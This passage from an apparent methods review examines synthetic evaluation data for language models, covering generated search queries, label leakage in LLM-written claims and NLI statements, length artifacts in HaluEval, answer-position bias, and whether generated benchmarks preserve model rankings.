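Bing's users started from a need for information, whereas GPT-4 started from a passage. A fairer comparison would give both the same starting point. *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation* (Ma, Wanyan and colleagues, 2026) came close by using 100 short descriptions of somebody's reason for searching. Crowdworkers had already written more than 10,000 queries from these descriptions without seeing any search results, and the study had eight LLMs do the same.

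Here the models' queries scored lower: with a plain prompt and a keyword-matching search system, their NDCG was 0.161, compared with 0.203 for the human queries. But much of this gap probably comes from missing judgments. Assessors had judged 91% of the top ten results for the human queries but only 59% for the models' queries, and NDCG treats unjudged results as irrelevant. On bpref, a score designed for incomplete judgments, the models' queries scored higher, at 0.213 to 0.169. That order reversed again when a neural model re-sorted the results, so the experiment doesn't show which queries were easier.

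The generated queries also differed from the human ones in vocabulary. One description was about a friend worried about mad cow disease after a trip to Britain. A person might search for the disease's symptoms in humans, while an LLM's query mentioned prion disease, NHS guidance and "variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob", terms the friend might learn from the results. About a third of the queries from the plain prompt contained at least one term that was prominent in relevant documents but absent from the description and from every human query. Annotators confirmed that 45% of a sample of these terms needed research, or 68% when they included terms a searcher could know only from personal experience.

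Specific wording in the TREC collection's generated queries could come from the passage in the prompt. Ma and colleagues gave their models no passage, so some specific wording must come from what a model learned about the subject in training.

### Students' questions to a university chatbot

The TREC comparison was between individual queries. A set of synthetic queries can also differ from a set of human ones in how it is distributed over topics and documents, even if each synthetic query looks like something a person would type. Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, measured that distribution for a chatbot at a faculty of Warsaw University of Technology. The chatbot uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a retriever searches for relevant documents and an LLM writes an answer from them.

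With its default settings, Google's Gemini Notebook, a tool for working with documents, generated 1,851 questions from the faculty's web pages and PDF files. The chatbot had no users yet, so Kucia and Gawlik surveyed students about what they had recently needed to know. This gave 322 authentic queries from 89 students. Two people who knew the website well then looked for a page or document that answered each query, and found one for 165 of the queries.

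Kucia and Gawlik compare the two sets on five dimensions:

| Dimension | Measure | Synthetic | Authentic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent distribution | Share of the three most common topics | 37.3% | 59.0% |
| Question length | Mean number of words | 15.7 | 6.8 |
| Source coverage | Number of different sources | 165 | 53 |
| | Share of the three most common sources | 15.1% | 44.4% |
| Evaluability | Queries without a single source that answers them | 0% | 49% |
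| Retrieval | Right source among the first five results (Hit@5) | 0.82–0.90 | 0.53–0.55 |

Students wrote queries like "Session end date?", while Gemini Notebook generated full sentences about the conditions for registering for the next semester. More than a quarter of the students' queries were about class schedules, compared with 8% of the synthetic ones. The synthetic queries were about internships four times as often as the students' were, and none covered the academic calendar as a separate topic.

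The counts of 165 and 53 sources exaggerate the gap, because the first comes from 1,851 questions and the second from 165. A random sample of 165 synthetic questions would cover only about 105 sources, even if the full set were spread evenly across its 165 sources. The shares of the three most common sources depend less on sample size, so they are a better comparison, and they still differ by a factor of three.

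Excluding the 157 authentic queries that had no single source document also raises the concentration. Some of these queries needed live data or personal details, and others were too vague to match with one document. The academic calendar answers 25% of the queries that have a source, but only about 13% of all 322. All the queries in the academic calendar category had a single source, compared with only 47% of those about class schedules, so the retrieval test leaves out much of what students most wanted to know.

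### Five pages that answer half the queries

Kucia and Gawlik show how the concentration of queries on a few pages affects scores, using a program that ignores the question and always returns the five most requested pages. Hit@5 counts a query as a success if the right source is among the first five results. The program succeeds on 90 of the 165 authentic queries, a score of 0.545. On the synthetic set, where questions are spread over many more documents, it scores 0.233.

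The chatbot's real retrievers did no better on the authentic queries:

| Method | Hit@5, synthetic | Hit@5, authentic | Seconds per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five most requested pages | 0.233 | 0.545 | – |
| Dense retrieval, ChromaDB | 0.820 | 0.527 | 0.33 |
| Dense retrieval, Qdrant | 0.849 | 0.545 | 1.57 |
| Hybrid retrieval, Qdrant | 0.896 | 0.527 | 2.70 |

Dense retrieval represents texts as lists of numbers, as SBERT does, and uses them to find the documents closest in meaning to the query. ChromaDB and Qdrant are databases for this kind of search. Hybrid retrieval adds BM25, a standard method that matches keywords.

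The retrievers still had some value despite the tie. The fixed program had an unfair advantage because it needs to be given the most requested pages in advance, and these were taken from the test queries themselves. It also does worse when only the first result counts, since always returning the academic calendar would be right for 25% of the authentic queries, while the retrievers put the right source first for about 32%. But it's impossible to tell from a Hit@5 of 0.545 alone whether a system understood the queries or was merely good at finding a few popular pages.

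Concentration can also lower a good retriever's score. If a formatting problem made the academic calendar impossible to find, a system could lose up to 25 points on the authentic queries. On the synthetic set, it could lose at most 5.5 points from any one page, because the most common source accounts for only 5.5% of the questions. The larger loss is realistic for students, but it mostly reflects one broken page rather than how well the retrieval method works in general.

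The synthetic score shows that the retriever can find documents from all over the collection when given a detailed question. But it gives little weight to the pages students need most, and it doesn't measure performance on vague questions or those with no answer in the collection. One remedy for the authentic set would be to calculate the success rate for each source separately and average the results. The fixed program would then score only 5/53, or 0.09. This average would be noisy, though, because many of the 53 sources can have only one or two queries.

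Sample size did not cause the drop in scores from synthetic to authentic queries. Kucia and Gawlik drew 1,000 random samples of 165 synthetic questions, and hybrid retrieval scored at least 0.824 on every sample. The drop also remained after they adjusted for topic. Van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, found lower scores on human questions in all four of their datasets, two of which contained real questions to company chatbots. The best-matching piece of text was usually enough to answer their synthetic questions, but the human questions often needed more than one piece.

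The students' queries came from a survey rather than real use, and students may write more briefly in a survey than to a chatbot. The 322 queries are also not independent, because they came from 89 people. A generator instructed to imitate students might have matched their queries more closely than Gemini Notebook did with its default settings.

### Choosing a retriever on synthetic queries

Kucia and Gawlik conclude that the synthetic test selects the wrong system, because hybrid retrieval is best on synthetic questions but not on authentic ones. The reversal is weak evidence for this, since hybrid retrieval found the right source for 87 authentic queries and dense retrieval in the same database found it for 90. A safer conclusion is that adding keyword matching did not help on the authentic queries and made each search take 1.7 times as long.

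Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *The Coverage Illusion*, found a similar problem at the Danish National Encyclopedia. They compared 1,000 queries from its search logs with three synthetic sets of the same size, which LLMs had written from articles or rewritten in another style. Real queries averaged 7 words and synthetic ones 10 to 20. The developers had to decide whether to use HyDE, a slow method in which an LLM writes a hypothetical answer and the system searches for similar text. On real queries, HyDE raised the share with at least one result from 72.2% with hybrid retrieval to 86.4%. On generated questions, the gain was more than twice as large, at 32.9 percentage points, even after they had been rewritten as keywords.

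Hussain and Nielbo draw a stronger contrast, saying that synthetic queries suggest a need for LLM help in over 90% of cases, compared with 27.8% for real ones. These figures appear to use different criteria. The 27.8% is the share of real queries for which hybrid retrieval returned nothing, and by that criterion the figure for the synthetic keyword phrases would be about 40%.

Adding keyword matching to dense retrieval raised the share of real queries with a result from 62.6% to 72.2% in Denmark, but it did not help in Warsaw. The Danish measure counts any result, while the Warsaw one counts only the right source. The queries also differ. Encyclopedia users often type the name of a topic, such as "Human anatomy", which is likely to appear in the relevant article. A student who types "Session end date?" may need a calendar page that uses other words. Which retriever works better on short queries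 can therefore depend on whether users know the words in the documents they need.

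## Claims and answers whose wording gives away the label

Unlike a search query, a claim has a label, which its wording can reveal. Prompts often specify the label because models can otherwise write mostly true claims, as GPT-3.5 did when Ashok and May left the choice open. Prompting for false claims corrects the balance, but it can also leave traces of the label in the wording.

### Hiding the evidence

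Researchers test for label leakage by training a classifier on claims and their labels, without the evidence text, and measuring its accuracy on claims it has not seen. The result suggests leakage only if this accuracy is higher than the accuracy of always choosing the most common label.

Human-written data often fails this test, as Gururangan and colleagues found with SNLI. The wording of FEVER's claims also gives away the label, although the dataset's interface discouraged the word "not". According to *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026), Schuster and colleagues showed in 2019 that models given only the claim could compete with models that read FEVER's evidence.

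A high score can also come from factual knowledge, since a large model may have learned which US county has the most people. This matters little for SNLI, whose premises are image captions, but more for claims about history or law. A classifier that only counts words has almost no information about the world, so a high score from one is better evidence that the wording gives away the label.

A low score can also mislead. *SEA-NLI* (2026) introduces a dataset about Southeast Asian culture with the same three labels as SNLI, and tests how well two 27-billion-parameter models guess the label without the premise. They scored between 21 and 29 on F1, which combines how many of a label's items a model finds with how often it is right when it assigns that label. Random guessing would score 33.3, and *SEA-NLI* concludes that simple artifacts are not a problem. But both models are general-purpose,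 and if they weren't trained on the dataset's labels, they had no opportunity to learn which words go with which label. A model that always answered "might be true", a sensible response to a missing premise, would score only about 17 if the three labels were equally common.

### SNLI rewritten by three LLMs

Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, ran the test on LLM-written versions of SNLI. They gave GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B nearly the same instructions as SNLI's crowdworkers, along with a third of the captions in the training set. Each model wrote three statements per caption, one for each SNLI label, which produced 133,629 training items per model. The researchers dropped a fourth model, Google's PaLM 2, because they agreed with only 77% of its labels in a sample of 300.

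Given only the statements, BERT predicted 86% to 96% of the labels correctly in the three synthetic sets and 72% in the human-written one, compared with 33% by chance.

Checking the labels would not have revealed this problem. Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels, compared with 92.7% of SNLI's. They agreed with the label on every statement in the sample that GPT-4 had written to be false. For example, "Two women are swimming in a pool" works as a false statement about two women hiking in the wilderness, but GPT-4 used the same idea for thousands of other captions.

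Proebsting and Poliak call a word a giveaway if at least 80% of its uses fall under one label. The table lists the most frequent giveaway word for each writer and label, with the number of uses:

| Writer | Had to be true | Might be true | Had to be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (SNLI) | Humans (128) | tall (418) | sleeping (1,747) |
| GPT-4 | person (11,764) | to (7,087) | swimming (16,281) |
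| Llama 2 | person (22,264) | Someone (4,092) | celebrity (2,359) |
| Mistral | There (16,707) | be (5,154) | The (38,491) |

GPT-4 wrote 44,543 false statements, and roughly a third of them mention swimming. About 92% of the uses of "swimming" are in false statements. Only about 3% of the human-written false statements mention sleeping. A classifier that used only the counts of ten words scored above 60% on every synthetic set, but it barely beat the baseline on SNLI.

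Some of these patterns come from the instructions. SNLI's sample "might be true" statement contained a purpose clause, and GPT-4's two most common giveaway words for that label were "to" and "for". Two of Llama's giveaway words, "Someone" and "catch", appear in the sample.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the LLMs, because one model wrote each synthetic set, while a large pool of workers wrote SNLI. A single person inventing 44,543 false statements might also repeat a favourite one. SNLI's guidelines also advised workers not to reuse a sentence, but the models could not follow such advice because they were prompted separately for each caption.

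Individual habits are only part of the explanation. Classifiers trained on one model's statements also did well on the other models'. A version of BERT trained on the human-written statements scored 88% on GPT-4's statements, compared with 72% on other human-written ones. GPT-4 seems to have used many of the same shortcuts as the crowdworkers, but more consistently.

All three models date from 2023, and the researchers used one prompt and no filtering. A newer model given its earlier statements might repeat itself much less.

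### False claims made by negation

Many of SNLI's false statements describe a different scene, but in claim verification, developers more often make a false claim by altering a true one. Putta, Devasier and Li (2026) did this in *CaseFacts* with claims about US Supreme Court rulings. One LLM, Qwen3, wrote true claims from expert summaries of the cases, and another, Gemma 3, turned some of them into plausible false ones. The false claims averaged 212 characters and often contained a condition beginning with "unless", so a program could have recognized many of them without knowing any law.

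Putta and colleagues noticed this and had Gemma 3 rewrite each false claim as a short general principle. This cut the false claims' average length to 108 characters and, they say, made their style match that of the true ones.

Equal length removes one clue to the label, but others may remain because Qwen3 worded the true claims and Gemma 3 worded the false ones. A classifier might learn to tell the two models' prose apart. Putting the true claims through the same rewriting step as the false ones would reduce this risk. Training a classifier on only how often each word appears in the final claims would show how much the wording still gives away the label.

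In an experiment in *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025), the wording of synthetic claims seemed to give away the label less than the wording of human-written ones. People wrote the negated claims in SciFact, and a classifier trained on SciFact claims without their evidence scored well above chance on other claims from the dataset. Classifiers trained on claims generated by BART, an older language model, and automatic negations of them scored close to chance on the same human-written claims.

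But this result doesn't show that the generated claims are free of leakage, because the test contained none of them. Their false versions could have giveaway words that SciFact's annotators never used. The work gives a difference between the two kinds of claims as a possible explanation. Proebsting and Poliak's results show how misleading such a test can be. Their classifiers did much worse on SNLI after training on synthetic statements, even though those statements leaked heavily. To measure leakage in a synthetic set, researchers have to train and test on claims from that set.

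### ChatGPT's false answers in HaluEval

Leakage is especially likely when people write the correct items and a model writes the false ones. Any difference between human and machine writing, such as the longer answers that Ashok and May found, then becomes a clue to the label.

*HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) used this design for a benchmark on hallucinations, which are statements by an LLM that are false or not supported by its source. The researchers took 10,000 HotpotQA questions with answers recorded by people, and had ChatGPT write a false answer to each question. They also created 10,000 false dialogue replies and 10,000 false news summaries in a similar way.

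For the questions, ChatGPT received a background text, the question and the correct answer, with instructions to write an answer that sounded plausible but was wrong. The prompt described four kinds of error:

- contradicting the text
- misunderstanding the question
- answering too generally or too specifically
- drawing a conclusion that the text doesn't support

ChatGPT wrote one false answer from the complete instructions and another after receiving them bit by bit in a conversation. It was then prompted to choose the better of the two, so that the benchmark would contain the more convincing one.

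The instructions also let the false answer be about five words longer than the correct one. Li and colleagues presumably meant this as an upper limit, but HotpotQA's recorded answers average 2.2 words, so a false answer that used the full allowance would be more than three times as long as a typical correct one. The prompt's example keeps the length the same, changing "U.S. Highway 60" to "U.S. Highway 70", but ChatGPT was not required to do the same.

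*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) charts answer lengths in HaluEval and shows that false answers tend to be longer than correct ones for questions, dialogues and summaries. The paper does not report how well length alone would separate the two, so it is unclear how much length gives away the label.

The models that Li and colleagues tested seem to have made little use of answer length. Each of the 11 LLMs was given either the correct or the false answer to a question, chosen at random, and had to decide whether it contained a hallucination. Claude 2 scored highest on the questions, at 69.8%, and ChatGPT scored 62.6%, where guessing would give 50%. Li and colleagues suspect that the task was hard because the false answers look so much like the correct ones. That may be true for a reader who has never seen the benchmark. But a detector trained on part of HaluEval could learn that its longer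 answers are more often false, which the tested models couldn't do because Li and colleagues did not train them on it.

Length is only one possible clue. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, report that a simple measure of text similarity can get near-perfect scores on widely used hallucination benchmarks because of artifacts in those benchmarks. When they controlled for these artifacts and tested 22 detection methods on 12 models and six datasets, most of the established methods scored near chance. The consistent exceptions were two methods, one of them their own, that learn from labelled examples of a model's internal activity.

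### Length and models' natural errors

*The Illusion of Progress* cites the greater length of HaluEval's false answers as evidence that verbosity and hallucination are fundamentally related. This is poor evidence, because ChatGPT wrote the false answers on request and was allowed to make them longer. The paper's main experiment is more informative, because it uses errors that models made when they were supposed to answer correctly.

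Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B answered questions from TriviaQA, SQuAD and NQ-Open, a set of real Google searches. GPT-4o mini compared each answer with the dataset's recorded answer. Each model wrote both right and wrong answers under the same instructions, so a detector could not tell them apart by recognizing the writer.

The paper scores detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. A useless detector scores 0.5 and a perfect one 1. With five examples in the prompt, the averages over the three datasets were:

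| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Mean length of several answers to the same question | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Semantic entropy (how much several answers differ in meaning) | 0.773 | 0.732 |

Length is therefore a moderate signal, and it performs fairly close to a more elaborate method. Refusals may account for part of this, because the paper counts them as hallucinations and "I don't have enough information to answer this question" is longer than most correct answers. Llama refused 924 of 4,150 SQuAD questions. But length still scored 0.729 for Mistral on TriviaQA, where it refused only 11 of 3,842 questions, so refusals can't explain the whole effect.

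Length looks far more powerful when the labels themselves depend on it. Many earlier studies labelled answers with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and the recorded answer share in the same order. It then combines that sequence's share of each text into an F1 score, and an answer below 0.3 counts as a hallucination. Suppose the recorded answer is "1813" and a model writes, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." The answer is correct, but only one of its 12 words matches:

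$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \frac{1}{12} \cdot 1}{\frac{1}{12} + 1} = \frac{2}{13} \approx 0.15$$

ROUGE-L would label this answer a hallucination, as it does every correct answer of six words or more when the recorded answer is a single word. Without examples in the prompt, length alone scored 0.908 for Mistral under ROUGE-L labels but only 0.644 under GPT-4o mini's labels, so most of the apparent success came from the ROUGE-L labelling rule.

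Longer outputs can also contain more errors because they make more statements. If each statement has an independent 10% chance of being false, an answer with three statements has a 27% chance of containing at least one error, and an answer with fifteen has a 79% chance. This may partly explain the results of *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of models that interpret chest X-rays, where length alone scored 0.782. Among the longest fifth of responses, 97.3% contained a hallucination. But the shortest fifth had more errors than the next fifth (59.1% compared with 34.6%), because one model often gave short wrong answers.

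To test whether a detector does more than measure length, researchers can compare answers of similar length. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) matched right and wrong answers from four models within length ranges, and a detector that saw only the length then scored between 0.50 and 0.53. For natural errors, matching by length also removes useful information, so it helps with comparing detectors but doesn't predict how well they will work in practice. For HaluEval, it would remove a clue that may not appear in the same form in users' conversations.

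Developers can also avoid the problem by collecting errors that models make in ordinary use. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) notes that most hallucination benchmarks use false answers written by LLMs, while those built from ordinary outputs lack controlled pairs of right and wrong answers. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) builds its benchmark entirely from real conversations, and annotators found hallucinations in 31.4% of the responses.

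HaluEval has a smaller part of this kind, in which people checked 5,000 ordinary ChatGPT responses and found hallucinations in 977. A program that always answered "no hallucination" would therefore score 80.5% on the full set, slightly more than the best of the 11 models (80.4%). With natural errors, authorship no longer gives away the label, but the labels are no longer balanced, so accuracy alone can make a useless detector look good.

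### The position of the correct option

Multiple-choice questions can reveal the answer through its position. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, Tang, Duan and Cai (2026) had ten LLMs write four-option questions about school subjects and news articles, and five models that can process images write questions about pictures. Llama models most often made A the correct option for school subjects and pictures. Qwen3 and DeepSeek models favoured B, and Gemini models favoured B and C. Nearly all the models made D the correct option too rarely.

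If B were correct in 40% of the questions, a student could score 40% by always choosing it. LLMs also tend to prefer particular letters when they answer, so one that favours B would have an advantage on this test even without detecting the pattern. Tang and colleagues compared the models' placement of correct options with an even split, not with placement by human question writers, so their results don't show that people spread correct options more evenly.

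Without the letters, the models put the correct option first even more often. Telling them to balance the letters helped. DeepSeek-Reasoner and Gemini 3 Pro then spread the correct answers almost evenly on the news questions, while smaller models still struggled. The preference seems to form early. Tang and colleagues could partly predict the correct letter from a model's internal activity while it processed the question, before it had written any options. When they altered that activity in a small Llama model, up to 22% of the correct answers moved from A to B.

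A developer can repair the test without understanding this mechanism by shuffling the options after the model has written them, so that each letter is equally likely to be correct. Shuffling doesn't change the question's meaning or difficulty, except in a few cases, such as when one option is "all of the above" or the options are dates listed in order. But it doesn't remove clues in the wording. If the correct option is usually the longest, it will still usually be the longest after shuffling.

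Shuffling can remove clues that come from order, but wording has no equivalent fix, because changing the words can change the meaning that determines the label. Replacing "swimming" in one of GPT-4's false statements produces a different statement, and somebody has to check again whether it is false. If a model does the rewriting, it can introduce new patterns in the wording.

Deleting the items that a classifier guesses correctly isn't a good solution either. It would leave only 4% to 14% of the statements in Proebsting and Poliak's synthetic sets, and the remaining ones would have the opposite pattern, with "swimming" suggesting that a statement is not false.

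A more reliable method is to use every claim twice, once with an evidence text that supports it and once with one that refutes it. The claim's wording then can't reveal the label, because the same words appear under both. Each group in CondaQA similarly pairs one question with several versions of a passage. But writing or finding the second text takes much more work than shuffling four options, and the edited texts can also contain words that give away the label. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* looks for shortcuts in the evidence that dataset builders attach to claims labelled "not enough info".

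## Benchmarks generated from documents: do models keep their rank?

Even without label leakage, a generated test may be easier or harder than a human-written one. A developer can still use the generated test to choose a model if the models that score higher on human-written questions also score higher on generated ones.

The order can change for two reasons. The change in difficulty may help some models more than others, for example if the model that wrote the questions does especially well on them. It may also bring the scores so close together that the order is due to chance. The seven models that Gill and colleagues tested changed order on CondaQA but not on DROP, though both tests were small.

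### YourBench: from documents to questions

*YourBench* (Shashidhar, Fourier and colleagues, 2025) presents software that turns a user's documents into a test. The software divides each document into chunks by meaning and has a model summarize the whole document. It then gives a model the summary and either one chunk or several related ones, and the model writes questions of different types and levels of difficulty. The software uses several models to write questions so that the test doesn't depend on the tendencies of one.

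The generator must support each answer with quotations from the chunk. The software compares the quotations with the chunk, scores the match from 0 to 1, and keeps only items whose quotations average above 0.85. This removes invented quotations, but small errors can pass. For example, "The lighthouse at Port Ellery opened in 1971" would score above 0.9 against a text that gives the year as 1871. An exact quotation may also fail to support the answer. The software then groups near-identical questions and keeps one from each group, giving it extra weight to account for those it replaces.

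Human raters judged about 85% of a sample of 2,000 questions to be valid. The rest had passed the automatic checks but were unclear, made no sense or could not be answered from their source.

### Eight models, seven subjects

To test whether models keep their rank, Shashidhar and colleagues recreated seven subjects from MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions. They used a few Wikipedia pages per subject and spent less than $2 on each. Eight models took both versions, with these average scores over the seven subjects, in percent:

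| Model | Original MMLU | Generated version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 84.8 | 73.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 83.4 | 69.9 |
| Qwen1 72B | 80.3 | 69.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.6 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0 | 66.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | 72.4 | 66.2 |
| Qwen1 7B | 62.0 | 59.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.0 | 42.8 |

The models are in the same order in both columns, so ρ = 1.00. (These averages come from the individual subject scores, because the averages printed in the paper don't match those scores and would give about 0.93.) But the models in second, third and fourth place are within 0.6 points of each other on the generated version, and each average has a standard error of about 0.9 points. Another sample of questions could easily have put these three in a different order.

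Shashidhar and colleagues also calculated a correlation over all 56 combinations of model and subject. It was only 0.30, far below the perfect result, mostly because the difficulty of the subjects changed. Average scores were 36 points lower on the generated social science questions than on the originals, but 8 points higher on the anatomy questions. Such shifts lower the pooled correlation even if the models keep their order within every subject. Within individual subjects, the correlation ranges from 0.81 to 0.98.

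The paper describes the generated questions as consistently harder, but its scores by subject don't support this. In 24 of the 56 combinations, the model scored higher on the generated version. Without social science and world religions, the generated version would be about one point easier on average.

Those two subjects may have a different problem, faulty answer keys. Seven of the eight models scored between 46% and 52% on the generated social science questions, compared with 80% to 92% on the originals. Faulty keys could bunch the scores like this because a model loses points on a wrongly marked question even if it knows the subject. The human raters checked questions from other documents, so we can't tell from their results how many of the social science questions were faulty.

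### Thirteen generators compared with human questions

Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, compared individual question generators. Their method splits a document at its section headings. A model lists topics in each section that would make difficult questions, then writes one question per topic. The models being tested don't see the document, so the questions measure what they know or can work out.

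For the human baseline, Majurski and Matuszek took 100 passages from each of 12 question-answering datasets, including SQuAD, HotpotQA and TriviaQA. Many of the human questions made no sense without the passage, such as "What day was the game played on?" Meta's Llama-4-Maverick rewrote them to include the missing context, such as which game was meant, and added three wrong options to each, so the baseline is partly machine-written.

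The table shows how well the ranking from each generator's questions agreed with the ranking from human-written questions. The last column gives the Pearson correlation between the scores themselves.

| Generator | ρ, multiple choice | ρ, open-ended | Score correlation, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Five generators mixed | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
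| GPT-4.1 | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| Phi-4 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.54 |

Llama-4-Maverick had the highest value of the 13 generators, 0.923, and the median was 0.79. A developer with no human questions to compare against can't know in advance which generator will do best. Llama-4-Maverick may also have had an advantage because it had rewritten the human questions. That probably doesn't explain its result, since it still reached at least 0.95 on multiple choice in an earlier comparison on fewer datasets, where other models did the rewriting.

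Majurski and Matuszek say that their findings hold for both question formats, but for most generators the rankings agreed less on open-ended questions. The mixed set's correlation fell from 0.91 on multiple-choice questions to 0.61 on open-ended ones. Among the generators with a multiple-choice correlation above 0.8, only Gemma 3 27B had a nearly as high correlation on open-ended questions. The three generators with the lowest multiple-choice correlations, all small models, had higher correlations on open-ended questions.

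They also used a different generator to recreate six subjects of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, from free textbooks. The rank correlation was 0.83. When they checked 120 of these questions by hand, 111 had a correct answer and were self-contained.

### Questions that were too easy

GPT-4.1 mini's multiple-choice questions were so easy that every model scored close to 100%. The ranking they produced correlated with the human one at 0.742 according to a figure caption, or 0.753 according to the main results table. Some small generators had lower rank correlations, but none had a lower correlation between scores.

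Majurski and Matuszek suspect that the questions were easy because they were long and detailed. One question asks how the overuse of antibiotics, particularly in livestock, speeds up bacterial resistance, and what this means for global health. Two of the wrong options contradict the question by saying that access to antibiotics prevents resistance and that their use in livestock has no significant effect. The third is about limited use instead of overuse. A reader who knows nothing about bacteria could choose the right option, more because of what the extra words give away than because of how many there are.

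Such a ceiling removes information about rank because the differences between models shrink faster than the random error. Suppose two models average 70% and 80% on tests of 400 questions, and their errors are independent. The gap is 10 points, with a standard error of about 3, so the weaker model would score higher less than once in a thousand tests. If easier questions cut both error rates to a tenth, the models would average 97% and 98%. The gap would be 1 point, with a standard error of 1.1, and about one test in five would end in a tie or put the weaker model first. Restoring the original reliability would take about 5,300 questions.

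Faulty questions make rankings less reliable. If 3% of the answers in the key are wrong, those errors can outweigh a one-point difference between two good models. A model that makes the same mistakes as the generator would even score higher because of them.

The ranking from GPT-4.1 mini's questions was still far from random, probably because the tested models ranged from very small to fairly strong. The weakest could still make enough mistakes to rank near the bottom. The ranking would have been much less informative for a developer choosing between two of the best models.

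### SHELF: model-written documents for libraries

In *SHELF*, Bommarito (2026) set out to test Majurski and Matuszek's claim that generated benchmarks can reproduce human rankings, using a different kind of data. SHELF consists of 62,899 documents written by language models, each with a specified subject and genre. The main task is to sort them into 21 subject classes used by the Library of Congress. Most of the tested systems are embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers, so the experiment doesn't show whether generated questions rank chatbots correctly.

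Bommarito ranked 24 models on SHELF and on two collections with human labels: passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of free books, and library catalogue records from LCSHBench. SHELF's rank correlation was 0.870 with Gutenberg and 0.765 with LCSHBench. The correlation between the two human-labelled collections was 0.958, which is a useful baseline that the question studies lack, because even two human-labelled tests don't rank models identically. SHELF seems to agree with them somewhat less than they agree with each other, but the margins of error overlap.

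The scores themselves did not carry over. A simple classifier based on word counts had an average F1 across classes of 0.88 on SHELF, 0.51 on Gutenberg and 0.56 on LCSHBench. One reason is that 19% of the generated documents contained the name of their class in the first 200 words, compared with 6% of the Gutenberg passages. Deleting all words related to a document's labels lowered the average score by 3.4 points on SHELF and 1.2 on Gutenberg, but the order of the models on SHELF barely changed (ρ = 0.987). These words therefore made SHELF easier without helping some models much more than others.

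Bommarito then repeated the comparison for three other tasks based on the same subject labels: finding documents, grouping them, and deciding whether two have the same subject. Before running these, he required a correlation of at least 0.6, with an error range that excluded zero, for at least three of the four tasks. All four passed against both human collections. They still passed after he removed three weak models, but the lowest correlation fell to 0.655, with an error range from 0.22 to 0.93.

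### Generators tested on their own items

*Efficacy of Synthetic Data as a Benchmark* (Maheshwari, Ivanov and El Haddad, 2024) had already treated models' scores and their rank as separate questions. Six models generated data for three tasks and were then tested on it: recognizing what a user wants, rating how similar two sentences are, and finding names in a text. The generated data usually preserved the models' order on the first two tasks, but less reliably on the third. With only six models, though, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) from 1 to 0.94.

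They also introduced a "bias factor" to measure whether a model does better on data it generated itself. It is the model's lead over the average of all the models on its own data, minus its lead on the other models' data. If a model scores 5 points above average on its own data and 1 point below average on the other models' data, its bias factor is 0.06, or 6 points.

Maheshwari and colleagues conclude that small models favour their own data and large ones don't, but only one of their three model families supports this. Mixtral-8x7B had a bias factor of 0.061, compared with 0.016 for the larger model in its family, and more than half of Mixtral-8x7B's total came from one dataset of tweets. The larger GPT model had a higher bias factor than the smaller one, and Llama 3 8B did slightly worse on its own data than on other models' data.

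Later experiments found a clearer effect. *Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared how seven models scored on tests they had generated themselves and on a human-written test. Each score was measured relative to the average of a group of other models. Models gained 0.103 on their own tests in mathematics and 0.058 on a version of MMLU-Pro. A gain of 0.10 means a model with an average score on the human-written test would score 10% above average on its own test.

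To find the cause, Yuan and colleagues kept the human questions but used each model's own answers as the key. This alone produced a gain of 0.092 in mathematics. Rewriting the questions in the model's own style had a much smaller effect, 0.021. So most of the advantage seems to come from wrong answers that a model writes into the key and repeats when it takes the test. If this also holds for questions written from documents, checking the answers against the source should help more than varying the style.

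A model can gain further if it also scores the answers. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts in four languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara, and then translate them into English. When an independent program scored the translations, each model ranked 0.09 to 0.24 places higher on its own texts than on the other models' texts. When the model that wrote the texts also scored the translations, the advantage grew to 0.26 to 0.55 places, and each model came first in its own ranking.

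The effect nearly disappeared when the models wrote the texts in English. Xu and colleagues suggest that models rely on their own repetitive phrases in languages they handle less well. Rahmani and colleagues, also using English texts, suspected a similar advantage for search systems from the same model family as the model that wrote the queries, but their evidence was weaker.

### When a ranking is likely to hold

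The number of questions a test needs depends mainly on how far apart the models are. If two models both score near *p*, their errors are independent and the true gap is *g*, then the gap is twice its standard error when the number of questions is

$$n = \frac{8\,p\,(1-p)}{g^2}$$

For models that score near 75%, detecting a 10-point gap takes 150 questions and detecting a 2-point gap takes 3,750. Fewer are often enough, because two models tend to fail on the same hard questions, which makes the difference between their scores less noisy.

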